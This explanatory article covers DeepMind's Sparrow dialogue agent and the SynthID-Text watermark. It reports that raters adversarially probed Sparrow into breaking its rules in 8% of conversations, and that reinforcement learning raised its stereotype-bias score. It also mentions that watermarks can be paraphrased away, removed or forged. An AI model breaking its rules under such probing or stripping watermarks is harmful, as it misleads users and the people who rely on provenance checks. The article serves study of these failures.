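Reranking requires more computation for every reply, because the system has to write and score eight. Reinforcement learning moves the extra computation to training. The reward for each reply was its preference score plus the average of its rule scores, after rescaling, with a small deduction for length. The training conversations included dialogues with people, hostile questions written by a language model, and conversations Sparrow held with itself. When the team trained a version on the preference reward alone, raters liked its replies much more, but it broke the rules more often. Adding the rule reward and the hostile conversations reduced violations.

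### What the rules achieved

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of their conversations. The original prompted model broke the rules roughly three times as often, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). The raters tested 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the four on helpfulness and a catch-all rule against harm.

When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a prompted model that always searched. An answer can pass this test and still be false, since the source may be wrong. In a small separate check, some of the authors rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, but the people asking the questions were not trying to elicit false answers.

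Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules work better than a general instruction not to cause harm. Pairs of raters judged the same dialogues both ways. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule. Specific rules also helped raters find failures. Raters with only the general rule rarely asked for financial advice, even though their instructions listed it as an example.

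The team then compared how well two classifiers detected dialogues that broke any rule. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random rule-breaking dialogue above a random acceptable one. The classifier that checked each rule separately scored 0.85, and the one that made a single overall judgement scored 0.77. With half the training data, they scored 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule-by-rule classifier did better with half the data than the other did with all of it. Checking rules separately may not explain the whole difference, because the rule-by-rule classifier was also given its task as a written question, whereas the other was an ordinary classifier. The test set was also small, at about 160 dialogues.

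A general rule is still useful, because at least 19 of the 566 dialogues in which raters probed for any kind of harm revealed problems that none of the specific rules covered.

### Five rules and a bias that training made worse

Training did not reduce violations of the five rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support a medical answer or even a stereotype. Many of the people who chose the best replies had never worked on the rules and may have rewarded violations without knowing it. The team had also collected less data on some rules to protect raters' well-being. The lack of data explains the result for insults better than for medical advice, which had 1,168 ratings. The rule against threats had only 517 ratings and is not among the five.

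Another failure does not show up in any single reply. An agent can obey the rule against stereotypes in every sentence and still, for example, rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. The team looked for such patterns with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and the right answer to them is "I don't know". The bias score for these questions is

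bias = (share of questions answered) × (lean towards stereotypes)

where the lean is 1 if every answer fits the stereotype, −1 if every answer contradicts it, and 0 if the two balance. The average score rose from 0.05 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 after it, and it rose in 10 of 11 categories. Much of the increase apparently came from Sparrow admitting ignorance less often. With a constant lean of 0.2, for instance, answering 50% of the questions instead of 25% would double the score from 0.05 to 0.10. Raters who compare replies one at a time have no way to see this, and they may well prefer a definite answer.

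### Who writes the rules

DeepMind's researchers wrote Sparrow's rules after reading earlier work on harmful language and consulting legal and other experts. DeepMind called the rules preliminary and said that a better set would need input from users and affected groups as well as experts. The raters also came from a narrow group. All were native English speakers with degrees living in the United Kingdom, and 81% were white.

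Glaese and colleagues point out that their method would enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones. They ask who should control the rules, whether the people affected should share that control, and whether those people can see which rules are in force. They also warn that wider participation would not solve every problem. The experiments don't settle these questions, because a low violation rate shows only that an agent follows the rules it was given.

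### Rubrics and constitutions

Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's leaders, told VentureBeat in 2022 that it was a research project and that DeepMind did not consider it ready to deploy. Developers have since built on the idea of training against written standards in two ways.

One approach is to make the standards more specific. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics, or checklists, written for individual prompts. A language model judges the replies against them, and its judgement becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) describes a version for essay feedback, in which each item has a weight and the judge decides separately whether the reply satisfies it. Compared with training on a single overall rating from a model, Gunjal and colleagues' best version improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test, and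 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. Rubrics also made smaller judge models more reliable, which resembles the Sparrow result on rater agreement, except that the judges are models.

Anthropic has moved towards broader principles. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes at length the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and is central to their training. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses the principles to criticize and revise its own answers during training. A spokesperson told the magazine that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to show good judgement in new situations.

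Anthropic reported some evidence for this approach in May 2026. Training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably carried over better to unfamiliar situations. This suggests some caution about Sparrow's 8%, since the team trained and tested it with the same kind of probe, aimed at the same rules.

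## SynthID-Text and the watermarking of model-written text

See had only a minor credit on Sparrow but played a larger part in SynthID-Text, a watermark that lets DeepMind test whether one of its models wrote a passage. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature, describes the method and lists See second among its 24 authors. Google DeepMind (2024) also names her as a key contributor to the project, which Sumanth Dathathri and Pushmeet Kohli led. These credits don't show which parts of the method were hers.

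### Why mark text while a model writes it

In the abstract of a talk for a University of Edinburgh workshop in June 2025, See wrote that tagging AI-generated text promotes transparency, helps keep the information ecosystem sound and can improve the training of future models. Tags would presumably help with training by letting developers leave generated text out of the data.

A company could instead store everything its models write and search the records for a match. That would take an enormous archive, cooperation between companies and access to everybody's conversations. It could also train a classifier to recognize machine-written text, or look for statistical signs of it, as in DetectGPT, which Manning co-wrote. Such detectors need no records and can work on text from any company's model. But they do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, according to Dathathri and colleagues, and may wrongly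 flag non-native speakers' writing more often. They also rely on differences between human and machine prose that may shrink as models improve.

A generative watermark doesn't depend on those differences, because the program adds a signal as it generates the text. The watermark changes only the decoding, not the model's training. Some other watermarks alter finished text, for example by swapping synonyms or inserting special characters, which can leave noticeable traces.

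See's abstract lists four aims for a watermark: detectability, preserving quality, robustness and little added delay. Making a watermark easier to detect tends to reduce quality, since a stronger signal usually means a bigger change to the text.

### A tournament between words

To write each token, SynthID-Text combines the previous four tokens with a secret key to produce a number called the seed. The same four tokens and key always give the same seed, but to anyone without the key the seeds look random. SynthID-Text then uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin, for each round of a knockout tournament.

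The program then draws candidate tokens using the model's usual probabilities and pairs them at random. A likely token may be drawn several times. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round advances, and a coin toss settles ties. In a three-round tournament, eight candidates become four, then two, then one, and the program adds the winner to the text. DeepMind's experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would require drawing over a billion candidates, but a program can get the same result by calculating how each round changes the probabilities.

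Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the next word must be "grey" or "overcast" and the tournament has a single round with two candidates. The four possible pairs of scores are equally likely, and the table gives the chance that "grey" wins under each.

| Score of "grey" | Score of "overcast" | Chance of "grey" if the model gives it 0.5 | Chance of "grey" if the model gives it 0.9 |
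|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If the two words in the second row are equally likely, "overcast" wins only when both candidates are "overcast", which happens a quarter of the time, so "grey" wins the other three quarters. Across the four rows, the winning word has a score of 1 with probability 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, an average of 0.625. Ordinary sampling ignores the scores and would average 0.5. The watermark is this difference in average score, repeated over many words.

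With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is only 0.545. In general, for one round,

average score = 0.5 + ¼ (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

where pᵢ is the model's probability for token i. The sum is the chance that both candidates are the same token, in which case the match decides nothing. It is 0.5 for two equally likely words, 0.82 for the uneven pair and 1 when the model is certain, which leaves no watermark at all.

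### What non-distortion guarantees

A seed may favour "grey" or "overcast", but the bottom row of the table shows that, averaged over all seeds, each word keeps the probability the model gave it. Dathathri and colleagues call this single-token non-distortion.

The watermark preserves the model's word probabilities on average only if each match has exactly two competitors. With three, a word to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 would win with probability 0.9, 0.999, 0.729 and 0.9 in the four cases, an average of 0.882, so the rarer word would appear too often. DeepMind also offers this distortionary version, which leaves a stronger signal but somewhat reduces the quality of the text.

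A guarantee for single tokens doesn't by itself cover a whole response. If the same four tokens recur, they produce the same seed and the same preference, and earlier researchers had found that this can trap a model in repeating loops. See had encountered such loops in her story experiments, where low-k sampling caused them. SynthID-Text avoids adding to them by sampling normally whenever the same four tokens have already served as context in a response, which extends the guarantee to all of it.

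SynthID-Text's guarantee for a single response doesn't extend to a collection of responses. The key stays the same, so two answers to one question get the same seeds wherever their wording matches, and they vary less than they otherwise would. The program could store its contexts across many responses to prevent this, but that would take more computation and make the watermark harder to detect, so the team accepted some loss of variety.

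### Detection and entropy

To test a passage, the detector uses the key to recompute the seeds and then averages the scores of the passage's tokens. The test takes little compute because it does not require the language model.

Watermarks are much easier to detect in longer passages. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely words. Unmarked text would contain about 100 tokens with a score of 1, and text with a one-round watermark about 125. A detector that requires at least 117 would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages and catch about 89% of marked ones. At the same false-alarm rate, it would catch only about a quarter of marked passages of 50 tokens.

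Predictability matters just as much. If every choice in the 200-token passage were between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the detector would catch only about 14% of such passages. Raising the temperature increases the unpredictability of the model's choices, called entropy, while RLHF can reduce it. Larger and more advanced models also tend to be more certain of the next token, which may make their text harder to watermark.

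More rounds help by giving the detector more scores per token, but each round leaves less entropy for the next. After the first round, one of the two words that began equally likely often has a probability of 0.75, so there is less uncertainty in the second. The average score falls from 0.625 in the first round to about 0.609 in the second and 0.597 in the third. A simple average weights all rounds equally despite this decline, so Dathathri and colleagues also tried giving them different weights. For most experiments they used a Bayesian detector, trained on examples of marked and unmarked text, to estimate the probability that a passage carries the watermark.

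### Evidence from Gemini and from raters

DeepMind tested whether the watermark affected the quality of responses in Gemini, Google's public chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared users' ratings over about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant.

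The rates are shares of the feedback users gave, and people leave many replies unrated, so the number of ratings was probably far below 20 million. See and Manning found in 2021 that most users don't object even to a faulty reply. This matters less when comparing two models whose users had the same chance to complain, but thumbs-down ratings are unlikely to reveal a subtle change in style.

In a smaller test that required closer attention, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that need explanations of several sentences. Gemma 7B-IT, one of Google's open models, generated the answers. The raters showed no significant preference for either kind in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

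404 Media objects that the judges in such research are data scientists or people who ask AI to write for them, rather than people who care about writing. That is a fair criticism of the ratings, but the case for SynthID-Text doesn't rest on ratings alone. If the seeds behave like random numbers, a single marked response is no more likely than an unmarked one to contain a clumsy word, whatever the reader's standards. The case is weaker on variety between responses, which neither human test measured because users and raters judged answers to one question at a time.

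### Comparison with other watermarks

Dathathri and colleagues compared SynthID-Text with the best earlier watermark of each kind. They fixed the false-alarm rate at 1% and measured how many watermarked texts each method detected.

Gumbel sampling, based on a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, is also non-distortionary. It gives each token a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest u^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. SynthID-Text detected more watermarked text of the same length than Gumbel sampling did, especially at low temperatures. The two performed similarly when the model had more freedom in its choices. SynthID-Text also preserved more variety between responses at the same level of detection.

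Soft Red List is a distortionary watermark that splits the vocabulary at random into two lists and makes the words on one of them more likely. On texts of 200 tokens, the distortionary version of SynthID-Text was much easier to detect than Soft Red List for the same loss of quality.

The improvement adds very little time. With 30 rounds, Gemma 7B-IT took 15.615 milliseconds per token instead of 15.527, an increase of 0.57%. That is about twice the increase from Gumbel sampling (0.26%) or Soft Red List (0.28%), but the extra work stays constant as models grow, so the percentage increase is smaller for larger models.

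Commercial systems often speed up text generation with speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The team developed two ways to combine this with a watermark. One keeps the watermark as easy to detect but may slow the system down, while the other may weaken detection in order to preserve speed. In a test of the faster version, the large model accepted almost the same share of drafted tokens with the watermark as without it.

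### What a detector misses and what it proves

Short or predictable passages carry little watermark signal. Google DeepMind gives two examples of prompts that leave the model almost no choice of words: the question "What is the capital of France?" and a request to recite a Wordsworth poem. Computer code often has to be exact too, so Anthropic expects less watermarking there, though comments in the code leave more freedom. Editing and paraphrasing also weaken the signal, and thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

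OpenAI has published figures for its own text watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. These figures don't carry over directly to SynthID-Text. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat SynthID-Text but gives no numbers for the comparison.

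Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be too high. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 50 of which carry a watermark. A detector with that rate that catches 80% of the marked essays flags 40 of them and about ten unmarked ones, so about one accusation in five is false. Dathathri and colleagues tested the option of leaving uncertain cases unclassified, but then many texts get no result.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an estimate, because Dathathri and colleagues set their threshold using human-written answers to ELI5 questions, and other kinds of writing might produce a different rate. Teddy Furon of the French research institute Inria, who was on the programme of the same Edinburgh workshop as See, called evaluating false alarms the main pitfall in detecting AI-generated content. He thinks researchers have underestimated its difficulty.

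A correct detection also doesn't prove that the model is the text's author. Anthropic says that its watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved, and can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Claude translates a person's essay, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word.

The absence of a watermark is even weaker evidence of a text's origin, because companies have to choose to apply watermarks, and enforcing them on open models, which people can run on their own computers, is difficult. Dathathri and colleagues also acknowledge that people can deliberately remove or forge watermarks, and that this remains a subject of research. They recommend using watermarks alongside other detection methods.

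### Marked text and missing detectors in late 2026

DeepMind put SynthID-Text into Gemini after the live experiment, and believed this was the first large-scale use of a generative text watermark. Other large providers did not announce text watermarks until 2026. In his abstract for the June 2025 workshop, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh complained that none of the big companies had shown any public interest in identifying their models' text, though he overlooked Gemini.

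Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act prompted the change. It requires providers to mark "synthetic audio, image, video or text content", in the wording quoted by United Nations University, so that machines can detect it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Ball (2026) reports in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that systems already on the market had until 2 December. Organizations that publish AI-generated material have separate duties to disclose it, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*.

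A voluntary code of practice, with around 190 signatories, describes how to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a defence of the code by Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired its drafting. She argued that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and said the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussing it with major providers. At about that length, OpenAI's detector still misses one marked passage in five.

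Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text and that older models would get the watermark over the following months. The company chose to apply it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Stellman (2026) reports in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that much of Claude's text carried the watermark by 20 November. See's work with DeepMind therefore now affects a competitor's output as well.

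OpenAI chose a narrower rollout. In October it said it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and it let business customers elsewhere turn on the watermark for some models. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

Most readers still can't check text for any of these marks. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026, and Kohli, who had co-led the text project, announced it in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). But *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists 20 file formats, all for images, video or audio. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page also mentions only those three. In November 2025, when only selected testers had access, Google DeepMind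 invited them on its *SynthID* page to upload a "text snippet" too.

OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organizations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. Anthropic has promised a detection service for software developers, but Stellman found in November that most people still couldn't test Claude's text. Even if every company opened its detector, a reader might have to try several, because each company has its own key and Anthropic's detector can't identify text written by another company's model.
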